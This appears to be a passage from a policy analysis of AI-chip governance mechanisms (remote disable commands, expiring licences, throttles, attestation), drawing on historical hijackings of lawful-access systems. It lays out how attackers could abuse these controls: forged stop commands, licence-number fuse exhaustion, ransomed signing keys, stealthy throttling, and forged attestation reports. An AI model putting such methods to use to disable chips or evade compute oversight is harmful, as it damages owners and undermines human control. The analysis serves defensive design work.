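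Accounts differ on how much the wiretap systems helped the hackers. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data 'in perpetuity' for later attempts* (2026) describes them as targeting top politicians' communications by getting into these systems. The joint statement lists the private communications and the court-order information separately, without making that connection. An FBI official had said earlier that the wiretap systems were not necessarily how the hackers got in. At two victims, the hackers explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA equipment, as Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024) reports. Some of the flaws they exploited dated from 2018, and many carriers had never installed the available fixes, according to Defense One (2025).

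Salt Typhoon would thus have been a serious breach even without CALEA, since the call records and weak equipment would have existed anyway. The law added an especially valuable target to networks that were already poorly defended. The breach is strong evidence for the premise about concentrated targets, but it provides little evidence about how safe a wiretap system would be in a well-run network. A chip control, though, would also have to run in the existing networks of chip makers, data centres and contractors, which may not be well run.

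*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that, by the latest count, the group had breached at least nine large American carriers, including Verizon and AT&T. Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, estimated in February 2026 that the intrusions had affected more than 80 countries, and said the threat was "still very, very much ongoing" (CyberScoop, *FBI*, 2026). The number of Americans whose calls or messages the hackers obtained remains unknown. Gallagher also found that a report commissioned by the cybersecurity agency had warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks in June 2022, and that the agency kept it from the public for four years. A government that mandates access may therefore know about weaknesses in the surrounding systems and not tell the people exposed to them.

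The authority that holds the access can itself be breached. On 17 February 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on a network that it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The network held data from electronic surveillance and personal details of people under investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The intruders got in through the infrastructure of an internet provider's vendor. The Justice Department did not say who the intruders were or what they took. A chip regulator that relied on contractors to run its servers would have the same kind of exposure, and few regulators have the FBI's experience of protecting secrets.

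### The altered constant in Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015, Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and governments used to encrypt traffic between offices. One of the changes, made in 2012, replaced a single number in the firewalls' random-number generator, which let whoever chose the new number decrypt the traffic.

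Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so a device generates them from random numbers. Juniper's generator, Dual EC, came from a US government standard and works with two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and sP means P added to itself s times. The generator keeps a secret number s. It puts out most of the horizontal coordinate of sQ as its random number and uses the horizontal coordinate of sP as its next secret. Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

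sP = s(dQ) = d(sQ).

Working out d from P and Q alone is infeasible, but whoever picks Q can pick it in a way that lets them know d. That person can reconstruct sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, then multiply it by d to get the next secret. From then on they can predict every number the generator produces, including those that become keys.

Cryptographers had pointed out this possibility in 2007, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had designed the standard with a secret d in mind. Juniper said that it had chosen its own Q and passed the output through a second generator, which should have hidden the original output. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) that a programming error caused the software to skip the second generator,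 so the intruder only needed to replace Juniper's Q. The altered versions circulated for about three years, and nobody has published how many customers lost data. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had wanted Dual EC in the product and that hackers working for China had made the change.

No one has proven that the original Q gave anyone access, so Juniper is a doubtful example of hijacked government access. It more clearly shows a flaw in the "nobody but us" reasoning, which is that a secret key protects a way in only while outsiders cannot change the matching public number. The intruder at Juniper changed that number instead of stealing a key. Chips that check commands against a public number have the same weakness if an intruder can alter it.

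### Cars, phones and laptops

In February 2010, customers of Texas Auto Center, a dealer in Austin, found that their cars would not start or their horns would not stop. The dealer sold cars on credit and fitted them with a small box that let staff disable the ignition or sound the horn from a website when a customer fell behind on payments. Kevin Poulsen reported the case in *Hacker Disables More Than 100 Cars Remotely* (2010). Police traced the commands to a recently laid-off employee. The dealer had closed his account, but he logged in with a colleague's, found a list of about 1,100 customers, and began working through it in alphabetical order. He disabled more than 100 cars or set off their horns before the dealer reset every employee's password after about five days.

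This case is the closest small-scale match to a hijacked kill switch for chips. The function worked as designed, but an unauthorized person was using it. Staff used the system every day, so a working password was always available, and a single password controlled every car. Those are the first two premises of the escrow argument. The harm stopped once the dealer changed the passwords, as one would expect when a thief gains control of commands rather than records.

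Extortionists used a similar function in May 2014 to lock iPhones and iPads, many of them in Australia, and display a demand for up to 100 dollars. They logged in to the owners' Apple accounts and used Find My iPhone, which lets an owner lock a lost phone remotely. Apple said that nobody had breached its systems, and the attackers had probably tricked people into revealing their passwords or tried passwords stolen from other websites. The number of victims is unknown. Owners who had already set a passcode could still use it to unlock their devices, because the lost-phone function didn't replace it.

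The attackers needed a separate password for each victim, so this case doesn't support the premise that a single theft would give access to every device. If anything, it shows the value of giving each device's owner the only key to its remote lock. A mandated chip control can't work that way because it has to restrict the owner.

The third example involves LoJack for Laptops, a program for recovering stolen computers. A thief might wipe the disk, so laptop makers put a small module in the firmware that reinstalls the program whenever it is missing. The program then contacts its maker's server for instructions. In 2018, researchers at Arbor Networks found copies whose server address had been changed to one controlled by Fancy Bear, a hacking group that the United States has tied to Russian military intelligence. The address was easy to change because the program barely protected it. Because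 the altered copies looked like legitimate anti-theft software, many antivirus products ignored them.

Later that year the security company ESET found that the group had also built LoJax, which imitates LoJack's firmware module. LoJax wrote itself into the firmware of at least one victim's computer and reinstalled the altered program every time the computer started, even after the disk was replaced. ESET found the group's tools at government organisations in the Balkans and in central and eastern Europe. The spies copied a design that makes software hard to remove and easy to overlook, but they did not take over LoJack's own network or the laptops it protected. The case supports the premise about code with unforeseen uses. A chip control that resists removal by smugglers would be attractive to spies for the same reason.

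### How representative the cases are

Most of these cases concern spying. The Greece, Italy, Google, Salt Typhoon, FBI and Juniper cases all involved access to communications or records, and the group behind LoJax also used it to spy. Only the Texas car and locked iPhone cases involved disabling other people's devices. The larger published count is just over 100 devices, and both episodes were reversible. No outsider is known to have used a purpose-built kill switch to disable thousands of devices.

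The cases also support the premises about concentrated targets and extra code much better than the premise about powerful keys kept accessible, which rests mainly on reasoning, with some support from the Texas case. The intruders altered software, used someone else's password, abused their jobs or read files. None of them copied a master key that an authority kept for exceptional access. Thieves have stolen signing keys from chip and software makers, but no mandate required those makers to hold the keys.

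These cases don't show how often built-in access fails. Critics of exceptional access collected many of them because they were failures, and newspapers don't report on wiretap systems that work properly. Hundreds of carriers have run such systems for decades. Estimating how often outsiders take them over would require knowing how many systems there were, how long each ran and how many suffered an intrusion, and nobody has published those figures.

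A second bias has the opposite effect, because victims of successful spying don't know to complain. The Vodafone operation in Greece was discovered only because the intruders made a mistake in an update that they hadn't tested properly. The true number of hijacked taps is probably higher than the known number, but we can't tell from the known cases how much higher.

People notice when their devices are disabled, and a shutdown of a million phones would have been widely reported, so a lack of reported cases carries more weight for kill switches than for wiretaps. Phone activation locks are the most useful comparison. Since 2013, iPhone owners have been able to use a lock that makes Apple refuse to reactivate an erased phone without the owner's password. The system covers a very large share of the more than one billion iPhones in use. Individual thieves trick owners into releasing the lock,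 but there is no public record of anyone hijacking it to disable phones in bulk.

This is good evidence that a competent company can run a central control over a vast number of devices for years without disaster. It is weaker evidence that the annual risk is tiny. A break-in at Apple would be one event however many phones it affected, so the relevant number of trials is 13 years and not a billion phones. If the chance of a mass hijacking were p every year, the chance of 13 quiet years would be

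(1 − p)¹³,

which is 5% when p is about 21%. By the usual statistical standard, the quiet record rules out only risks above roughly one in five a year. Ten independent systems with the same risk and equally quiet histories would bring that down to about 2%, still uncomfortable for a control over a country's computing. Engineers may have good reasons to think Apple's risk is much lower, but those reasons come from its design and staff, not from the quiet years.

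The *New York Times* estimated in 2014 that lenders had put remote ignition switches in about two million American vehicles. The Texas incident affected about one in 20,000 of that number, and the borrowers the newspaper interviewed complained about how the lenders themselves used the switches. Locking cars or phones has evidently not appealed much to ordinary criminals. That may not hold for chips, because an idle data centre loses far more money in a day than a locked phone does.

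A lack of attacks in peacetime is weak evidence about what states would do with such access, because they have reason to save it for a war. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers sent commands to tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe and overwrote the data they needed to get online. Viasat, the American company that owned the network, reported in its *KA-SAT Network Cyber Attack Overview* (2022) that the hackers had entered the system it used to manage the modems. The modems had no mandated kill switch, but the hackers were able to disable them with ordinary management commands. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

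## Remote disabling and expiring licences

The hackers who attacked Viasat's network stopped each modem by sending it commands. A government could build a similar remote stop into AI chips, so that a working chip halts when it receives a signed order. It could also give each chip a licence that expires, so that the chip halts unless a new one arrives. The two designs carry different risks, though critics tend to treat them alike. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which has long opposed encryption backdoors, argues that licensing could create a backdoor through which attackers "could render all U.S. manufactured semiconductors useless". That fairly describes what a thief could do with a stop command. To stop licensed chips, an attacker would have to keep new licences from arriving, and the damage would depend mainly on how long the licences last.

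### Stopping a chip by command

In the simplest design, the authority uses a signing key to sign a short message containing the chip's identity number and an order to halt. The chip checks the signature, as it does for firmware, and shuts down if it is valid. A careful designer would also number the orders so that nobody could record an old one and resend it after the authority had lifted it.

A thief who copies the key can sign the same message for any chip. The message still has to reach the chip, but an intruder in a cloud company's network could deliver it to that company's chips, and someone who controlled the server that normally sends the orders could reach every connected customer at once. Chips that predate the mandate would lack the function, and chips with no outside connection would never receive the order, so the critics' word "all" is too strong even here.

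An export authority most wants to stop chips that have no outside connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) rejects an "off" signal because nobody can reliably send one to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. A smuggler has good reason to disconnect the chips, while a law-abiding cloud company has to stay connected to serve its customers. A stop command therefore works best against owners who have done nothing wrong, which makes it a bad tool for export control even if nobody steals the key. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) favour licensing, but they write in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that it does not imply a power to shut chips down at will, and that they do not advocate one.

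The remaining advantage of a remote disable command over an expiring licence is speed. An authority that discovered a dangerous AI system might want to stop its chips within seconds, and a licence with weeks left to run would not do that. It is unclear how well a command would work in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes both remote disablement and off-switches inside the chip as "requires R&D", its category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

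### How an expiring licence works

O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing system into three parts, following a 2024 design from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. A licence sets how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttle stops or slows the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) instead uses clock cycles, the regular pulses that pace a chip's operations. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can already count them and they correspond closely to time in use. Petrie put the whole mechanism in firmware so that the maker could add it to chips it had already sold.

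The process has six steps.

1. The owner reads each chip's identity number and sends it to the regulator, along with any information the regulator wants about the owner, the chip's location or its purpose. For chips with no outside connection, an email is enough.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip's maker can distribute the files from its existing servers.
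3. The owner loads the file into the chip's memory, where the firmware looks for a licence whenever the chip starts up or exhausts its allowance.
4. The firmware makes four checks. The identity number must match the chip, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be reasonable, and the signature must match the regulator's public number.
5. If the licence passes, the chip records its number in protected memory and adds the allowance to the meter, which counts down as the chip works.
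6. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under a week, and would need about 13 times as many to run for 90 days.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) sketches a sturdier version, in which a dedicated security module blocks the chip unless both its firmware and its licence are up to date. RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, leaves an unlicensed chip running at 1% of its normal performance. This design resembles Intel On Demand, a service through which customers buy licences to unlock extra functions on Intel's processors. Intel's service is evidence that licence checks can work in commercial hardware. It is less informative about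 the risk to owners, because a failed check there would disable some functions and not the whole processor.

None of the six steps lets anyone order a licensed chip to stop. The regulator's messages can only add to the allowance. An owner with 90 days of licences can disconnect the chip, and it will keep working for those 90 days whatever happens to the regulator.

### What a thief could do with the licence key

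Someone who steals the regulator's signing key can issue licences without permission. A smuggler with thousands of idle chips would pay well for that, and Petrie discusses a leaked key only as a way for owners to escape the control. The key wouldn't help a criminal who wants to shut down a cloud company, because new licences would only give the company more computing time. In principle, then, a stolen licence key is useful for evading the control but not for hijacking chips, which a stolen disable key would allow.

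Small design details can undo this. Petrie wants the chip to reject unreasonable allowances, such as a negative number. Without that check, a thief could sign a licence for minus 10¹⁶ cycles and wipe out the chip's remaining allowance.

The rule about licence numbers allows a similar attack, which Petrie's list does not include. Petrie suggests recording used licences in tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Suppose a chip has 100 of these fuses and its last licence was number 12. A thief with the key signs a one-hour licence with number 100 and gets it onto the chip through the owner's network. The chip accepts it because 100 is higher than 12. An hour later the chip needs a new licence, but no higher number exists, and the owner's stored licences, numbers 13 and 14, are now too low. The fuses are a good defence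 against owners who reuse licences, but they would also make this damage permanent.

A designer could close this gap by making the chip accept only the next number in the sequence and refuse any allowance shorter than, for example, a week. The fix is easy, but someone has to notice the problem before the fuses are built into the chips. Security experts missed a comparable flaw in Ozzie's scheme for unlocking phones, so this design may have other flaws too.

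An attacker could do more damage with the maker's firmware key than with the regulator's key. In Petrie's design the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so anyone who can sign firmware can replace it with their own. The chip would then reject every genuine licence and accept only the attacker's, much as Juniper's firewalls used the intruder's constant in place of the company's.

### Cutting off the supply of licences

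An attacker without the firmware key can stop licensed chips only by interfering with licence renewal. The crudest method is to block renewal by flooding the licence server with traffic, cutting its connections or encrypting the issuer's files and demanding a ransom.

An intruder inside the licence server could do subtler damage. The intruder could make the server attach the wrong identity numbers or reuse old licence numbers, so that owners received properly signed files that their chips rejected. The intruder could also leave the service running but shorten each new licence from 90 days to one, so that a later outage would do far more harm. The licence is a readable file, so owners could catch this if they had software that checked how long each licence lasted when it arrived.

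Coercing a licence issuer takes no technical skill. A gang might threaten the official who approves licences, or a government might order the issuer to refuse every request from a particular country. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because whoever can disable the chips has leverage over every country that depends on them.

All these methods work slowly if licences are long. Take a fleet of N chips with licences of L days and evenly spread expiry dates, whose owners renew each licence only when it expires. An outage of D days, where D is less than L, strands

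N × D/L

chips by the time it ends. With 100,000 chips, 90-day licences and a 3-day outage, that comes to about 3,300 chips. They stop one after another, so the average stranded chip is idle for half the outage, and the total loss is

N × D²/2L = 5,000 chip-days,

or 120,000 chip-hours. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, an assumed round figure, the owners lose $360,000. If they renew when 14 days remain, every chip has at least two weeks left when the outage begins, and none stops.

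A forged stop command would idle all 100,000 chips at once. If the owners needed three days to restore them, they would lose 7.2 million chip-hours, worth $21.6 million at the same rent, or 60 times the loss from the outage.

| Event, for 100,000 chips | Chips idle at the end | Chip-hours lost | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-day outage, 90-day licences renewed 14 days early | 0 | 0 | $0 |
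| 3-day outage, 90-day licences renewed on expiry | 3,300 | 120,000 | $360,000 |
| 3-day outage, 3-day licences renewed daily | 100,000 | 1.2 million | $3.6 million |
| Stop command to the whole fleet, reversed after 3 days | 100,000 | 7.2 million | $21.6 million |

The rental figures don't include the work that idle chips delay on other chips. If licences were renewed only on expiry, a training run on 10,000 chips would lose a chip about every 13 minutes during the outage, and the operator would spend the three days replacing chips and restarting the run. If the expiry dates fell at random among servers of eight chips, about 24% of the servers would contain at least one stopped chip by the end. Owners would probably prefer all the licences in a cluster to expire on the same day, so that an outage stopped a few clusters and spared the rest. But then an attacker who knew the dates could choose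 which cluster to stop. Renewing licences early avoids both problems, as long as the outage is shorter than the reserve.

A long interruption is much worse, because the loss grows with the square of its length. A 30-day outage would cost $36 million if the owner renewed licences on expiry, and about $10 million if the owner renewed them 14 days early and unused time carried over to the next licence. A server failure should not last a month, but a refusal by a coerced or hostile issuer could last indefinitely. Early renewal would then only give the owner time to negotiate, go to court or move the work to other chips.

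Regulators have reasons to keep the reserve small. Petrie suggests that they could delay new licences if somebody discovered a very dangerous AI capability, but a delay would have little effect for weeks if every chip had a long licence. Petrie also lists stockpiling as a way to evade the control, and proposes that owners prove they have used their old licences before they get more. But a stockpile is an honest owner's best protection against an attack on the issuer. Shorter licences make the system more like a kill switch. If chips had to renew every minute, anyone who took down the licence server could stop the whole fleet within a minute. The claim that attackers could disable every chip is therefore close to right for very short licences, but wrong for long licences that owners renew early.

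### Thousands of switches in one chip

An owner with the chip on a laboratory bench might defeat the firmware version by attacking its few critical parts, such as the meter and the memory for licence numbers. Petrie's later design, which also has much shorter licences, would therefore build thousands of independent "security blocks" into each chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. A block controls a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops that operation when its own allowance reaches zero.

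To renew a licence, each block generates a random number, which the owner forwards to the authority. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. Because the number is new each time, owners can't reuse or stockpile licences, and the attack with an inflated licence number no longer works.

Petrie observes that defenders usually have to win every time while an attacker has to win only once, and that this design reverses the rule, since a smuggler would have to get past every block without damaging the chip. For hijacking, the rule goes back to normal. If one halted block is enough to make the chip's results wrong, an attacker needs to halt only one. Accidental faults add up in the same way. If each of 10,000 blocks has a chance ε of halting wrongly in a year, the chance that the chip fails is

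1 − (1 − ε)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10,000ε

when ε is very small. To keep the chip's annual risk below one in a thousand, each block's must be below one in ten million. Petrie expects that ordinary chip-testing methods can keep such flaws under control, and random faults would in any case hit one chip at a time. A logical error that all the blocks share is more worrying, because the maker can't correct a circuit with an update. Petrie also recommends mixing several block designs, so that no single weakness unlocks the chip. This makes evasion harder, but a flaw in any one of the designs could then stop the chip.

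The blocks also depend heavily on being able to reach the authority. Their allowances start at zero every time the chip is switched on, and one of Petrie's calculations assumes two licences per block per day. To handle network failures, Petrie proposes making licences last for some days and preparing other routes, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. A request takes only about 10 kilobytes per chip, so requests from 100,000 chips would fit on a one-gigabyte memory stick.

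Restarts are a bigger problem, because an attacker could block renewals and then cut the power, and none of the chips would work again until their owner reached the authority. An accidental power cut while renewals were down would have the same result. In Petrie's firmware design, a restart also erases the unused part of a licence, but the chip can load another licence from its memory.

Petrie acknowledges that licence requests could leak information. An owner can't tell a random number from encrypted data, so a sabotaged chip could hide stolen data in its requests. Ten kilobytes is plenty for an encryption key but far too little for a large AI model.

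Petrie's design permanently wires the authority's public key into the chip's circuits. This prevents an intruder from replacing the key, which firmware can't guarantee, but it also prevents the maker from replacing it. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the matching signing key, the chips would be permanently disabled. A ransomware gang could disable them without understanding chips, by encrypting the authority's copies of the signing key and waiting for the licences to run out.

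Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places. Backups protect against destruction but give thieves more to steal. Suppose that an attacker has a 1% chance of copying any given backup and a 1% chance of destroying it, and that these chances are independent. With a single copy, both risks are 1%. With three copies, the chance that a thief gets at least one is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%,

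while the chance of losing all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. Independence is a generous assumption, since an insider who can reach one backup may be able to reach them all. Even so, the extra copies are a good trade for honest owners, because a stolen key helps smugglers and a destroyed key stops everyone. Petrie also suggests different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage in both cases, and a rule that several parties must sign together.

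Embedded blocks give the critics' claim some support, because an attacker could stop every chip that relies on the same key. "Backdoor" is the wrong word for this danger, though, since the attacker would not need to break into any of the chips.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose a control with more settings than on and off. It would slow a chip by restricting its on-chip memory when an AI system may be misusing the access its operators gave it. They think a full shutdown is too drastic because it also halts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure.

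Researchers tested ways to slow a chip on a simulated Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, running typical calculations from large language models. The four most effective controls were shrinking a shared memory store called the L2 cache, delaying its responses, lowering the rate at which it delivers data, and restricting access to a smaller memory inside each processing unit. Cutting a resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. A smaller cache greatly slowed the processing of a prompt but hardly affected the generation of an answer, and a slower cache did the reverse. Performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on a chip running at a billion cycles a second.

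The order to slow down could come from a detector on the chip or from a signed message sent by a trusted outside authority. With an outside authority, the throttle is a form of stop command, and anyone who stole the signing key could slow any chip the message reached. The worst case is milder than with a full stop, because a chip at a fifth of its normal speed still does some work. But slowing even one chip can slow a whole training run. The chips wait for one another at each step, so one that takes five times as long can hold up thousands of others until the operator finds and removes it.

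A slowdown is also easier to hide than a stop. An attacker who cut a rival's performance by 15% might escape notice for months while engineers looked for overheating or a congested network. Ma and colleagues give software no access to the controls, so that an AI system can't override them. If that also kept the owner's monitoring tools from reading the settings, it would help a hijacker. If software could read the settings but not change them, the owner could see that someone had slowed the chip, and an AI system still couldn't override the controls.

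RAND's choice of 1% performance for unlicensed chips is much closer to a shutdown. A service that normally answers in two seconds would take more than three minutes, and a three-day job would take most of a year. Unlike a fully disabled chip, one running at 1% might still let the owner save unfinished work and diagnose the fault.

### Failing open or closed

A control fails open if the chip keeps working when the check can't be completed, and fails closed if the chip stops. A stop command fails open, because a chip that receives no message keeps running. Honest owners would therefore lose nothing if attackers destroyed the authority's servers, but attackers could shut down their chips by forging a command. A licence fails closed, because otherwise a smuggler could keep a chip running forever by disconnecting it. This means an honest owner's chip will also stop if a renewal message doesn't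 arrive before the licence expires.

Designers can make an expiring licence less disruptive by letting the chip run longer between checks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes periodic reauthorisation for chips that lack a permanent connection, with inspections where necessary. A regulator could also add a grace period after expiry. A 14-day grace period would give a smuggler the same extra time as a licence that lasted 14 days longer, but it would help an honest owner more, because the chip could alert the owner when the licence expired and keep working while they fixed the problem.

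A failed check may also mean that someone is tampering with the chip, and the designs respond to this more harshly. Petrie's firmware compares several meters and discards the remaining allowance if they disagree. For the embedded design, Petrie suggests circuits that reset a block's allowance when they detect an attack through the power supply. Ansari describes a related proposal in which a chip that detects physical intrusion permanently disables itself by blowing its own fuses. These measures make sense against a smuggler with a laboratory, but a hijacker who controlled a server's power settings might be able to trigger them on purpose, and blown fuses could not be reversed. Whether that is possible depends on circuits that nobody has built yet, so it should be among the first things testers try.

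Failing closed does the most harm where people's safety depends on the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns of a risk to life if chips in health care or critical infrastructure shut down and the systems around them have no proper backup. The danger therefore depends on how good the backup is. A hospital whose doctors can read scans themselves when the software fails will have longer queues, while one that has come to rely on AI to monitor patients overnight could miss an emergency.

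Exempting hospitals from licensing would be hard. Many would rent computing from a cloud company whose chips also serve other customers, and smugglers could falsely claim a blanket exemption. A better option is to give chips that do critical work a longer licence, perhaps a year, in return for inspections. An attack on the licence issuer would then have to last for months before it affected those chips.

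Ordinary backup arrangements may not be enough if the same key or licence server can stop the chips at both sites. A hospital might pay for a second data centre in another region on the assumption that both are unlikely to fail together. If each is unavailable 1% of the time, independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, but a shared key or server means the failures are no longer independent. The backup would need chips controlled by a different authority or, with licences, expiry dates several months away from those of the main site.

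## Attestation: device identities, forged reports and revocation

Remote attestation lets a customer check that a distant machine holds a genuine chip running the maker's own firmware. A hospital moving its work to a backup data centre, for example, could check the machines there before sending them patients' records. Unlike a mandated kill switch or licence, this feature is already on sale. Nvidia introduced it with the H100 as part of confidential computing, a set of functions that hide a customer's data and models from the company running the server.

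### How an H100 proves its identity

Nvidia has published only part of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together much of the rest from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. The following sequence combines their account with Nvidia's documentation.

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret identity key into fuses in the chip. Every chip has a different one. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and signs a certificate for it.
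2. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its firmware and computes hashes of the firmware and important settings. It mixes some of these hashes with its fused secret to make a second key, the attestation key. Altered firmware would produce a different key.
3. The customer's checking software, called the verifier, sends the chip a random 32-byte number.
4. The chip puts this number into a report with up to 64 hashes and signs the report with its attestation key. Since the number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old report as a fresh one.
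5. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, which runs from the attestation key through the chip's identity to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root. It also queries Nvidia's revocation service to find out whether Nvidia has withdrawn any certificate in the chain.
6. The verifier checks the report's signature and random number, downloads Nvidia's signed lists of correct hashes, and compares them with the chip's.
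7. If everything matches, the customer can mark the chip as ready and release secrets to the machine, such as the key to an encrypted AI model.

A valid report shows which firmware the chip loaded, but not that the firmware is free of bugs or that the rest of the server is safe. Nvidia's protection works only alongside similar protection in the server's ordinary processor. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks into that processor's protected area also undermines the AI chip's protection.

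Outsiders also have trouble testing the system because most of it is closed. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers, the small stores that hold its settings, with the access of an attacker who runs the server. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them but left 1,042 readable fields, and Nvidia has not published what most of its registers do. A readable field isn't necessarily a flaw, but independent experts can't rule that out without knowing what the field is for.

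### What each stolen key is worth

A thief who copies one chip's secret key can impersonate only that chip. A regulator with a register of chips might notice the same identity turning up in two places. But a customer who rents a machine usually doesn't know which chip to expect and will accept any genuine one in good standing, so one copied key could make any number of false machines appear genuine. A spy agency could buy a chip of its own, extract the key, and use it to make a server full of spyware look safe. The same key could also fool a location check that relies on attestation to identify the chip.

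Anyone who obtained the key that Nvidia's system uses to certify individual chips could sign certificates for thousands of imaginary chips. That system's certificate is one of two that link Nvidia's root certificate to a chip's own, and the other is for the chip model. Each imaginary chip could have a different identity, so looking for duplicates wouldn't expose them. Checking them against a complete list of the chips Nvidia had made would expose them, if verifiers had access to one.

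Nvidia could revoke the certificate for the stolen key, but verifiers would then reject every genuine chip that depended on it. Because Nvidia keeps the chips' public keys, it could probably issue new certificates without replacing any hardware. Until it had issued them all, customers would have to choose between accepting some fake chips and rejecting real ones. Waiting for the old certificates to expire wouldn't help. In a sample result from Intel (2026), whose attestation service also handles Nvidia chips, the chip's certificate is valid until the end of 9999.

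Many customers send reports to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which checks them and returns a signed verdict. Intel's service normally forwards reports from Nvidia chips there too. An intruder who controlled Nvidia's service could approve false reports and reject true ones for everyone who relied on it. Customers who ran their own verifiers wouldn't rely on its verdicts, but they would still need Nvidia's revocation data and lists of correct hashes, which an intruder might also corrupt.

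This is the easiest of the three losses to repair, because the chips' own keys are still secret. Nvidia would have to clean up the service and change the service's keys, but it couldn't undo the harm to a customer who had already sent a valuable model to a spy's machine.

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the hardware extracted attestation keys from widely used processors. A valid report is therefore good evidence that someone has a genuine device's key, but weaker evidence about the machine that sent it, depending on who could have handled the hardware. The need for physical access stops a criminal working from another country, but not a state that can buy the same processor and work on it in a laboratory. Because Nvidia's scheme relies on the processor beside the AI chip, a stolen processor key might be enough to deceive a customer even if the AI chip's own key were safe.

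Forged reports could also incriminate someone. O'Gara and colleagues worry that owners might copy a chip's key to report false information about their own work. A hijacker could use the same method to make a rival laboratory appear to have exceeded a legal limit on training, or a country appear to have broken a treaty. The random number in step 3 gives some protection, because the forger would have to control part of the route between the inspector and the chip to answer a live challenge.

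### When a withdrawn certificate stops a chip

Attestation alone doesn't let anyone control a chip. The chip produces a report and behaves the same way whatever the verifier concludes. Even in confidential mode, Nvidia lets the user or the user's management software mark the chip as ready. If the chip fails the check, its owner can turn confidential mode off and run ordinary work.

Attestation gets its power from software that refuses to use a chip without a valid report. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of rules for protecting AI models, would have chips authenticate one another before they exchange data. A chip that couldn't prove its identity would still work alone, but it couldn't join a training run.

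O'Gara and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which each chip exchanges data only with authorised chips, up to a maximum number that a regulator can change. If the regulator lowers the maximum, the chips limit or shut down their links. They consider an attacker who raises the maximum to evade the control, but a hijacker would lower it. Lowering it far enough would make large training runs impossible, though every chip would still run.

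*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) goes further and discusses chips that refuse to run non-compliant work, perhaps by combining certificates about the work with expiring licences. The chip's owner couldn't turn the requirement off.

In systems like these, revoking a chip's certificate could work as a disable command. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* already recommends that users stop using a chip or software whose certificate has been revoked and get a replacement. It calls a revoked driver or firmware version "no longer usable", although the user can install another version.

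Genuine chips can also fail attestation by mistake. Nvidia repaired some H100-generation chips by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changed the hashes in their reports. Five older driver versions didn't recognise the repair as legitimate, so chips that worked normally could fail the check. Nvidia said this was not a security problem and told customers to install a newer driver. It didn't say how many chips were affected.

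A mistaken revocation could affect many more. Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 chips, all its customers insist on attestation, and the revocation service starts reporting every chip's certificate as revoked. Little would happen at first. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation is typically a one-time event when a workload starts, so work already running would continue. Some new work might also start, because a sample answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours, and a verifier that stored such answers could keep accepting the chips for up to a day.

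Chips would become unusable as their current workloads ended, because new ones could not start. The arithmetic is the same as for licences, with the time between starts replacing the licence's length. If no verifier stores old answers and each chip starts new work weekly, at evenly spread times, a three-day error would block about 43,000 chips by its end. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, the lost time would cost $4.6 million, about a fifth of the loss from a stop command to the whole fleet. With daily starts, every chip would be idle after one day and the loss would be $18 million, compared with $21.6 million for the stop command.

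Large training runs could fail sooner, because any server brought in to replace a broken one couldn't pass the required attestation. Operators could protect themselves by keeping spare servers that had already passed.

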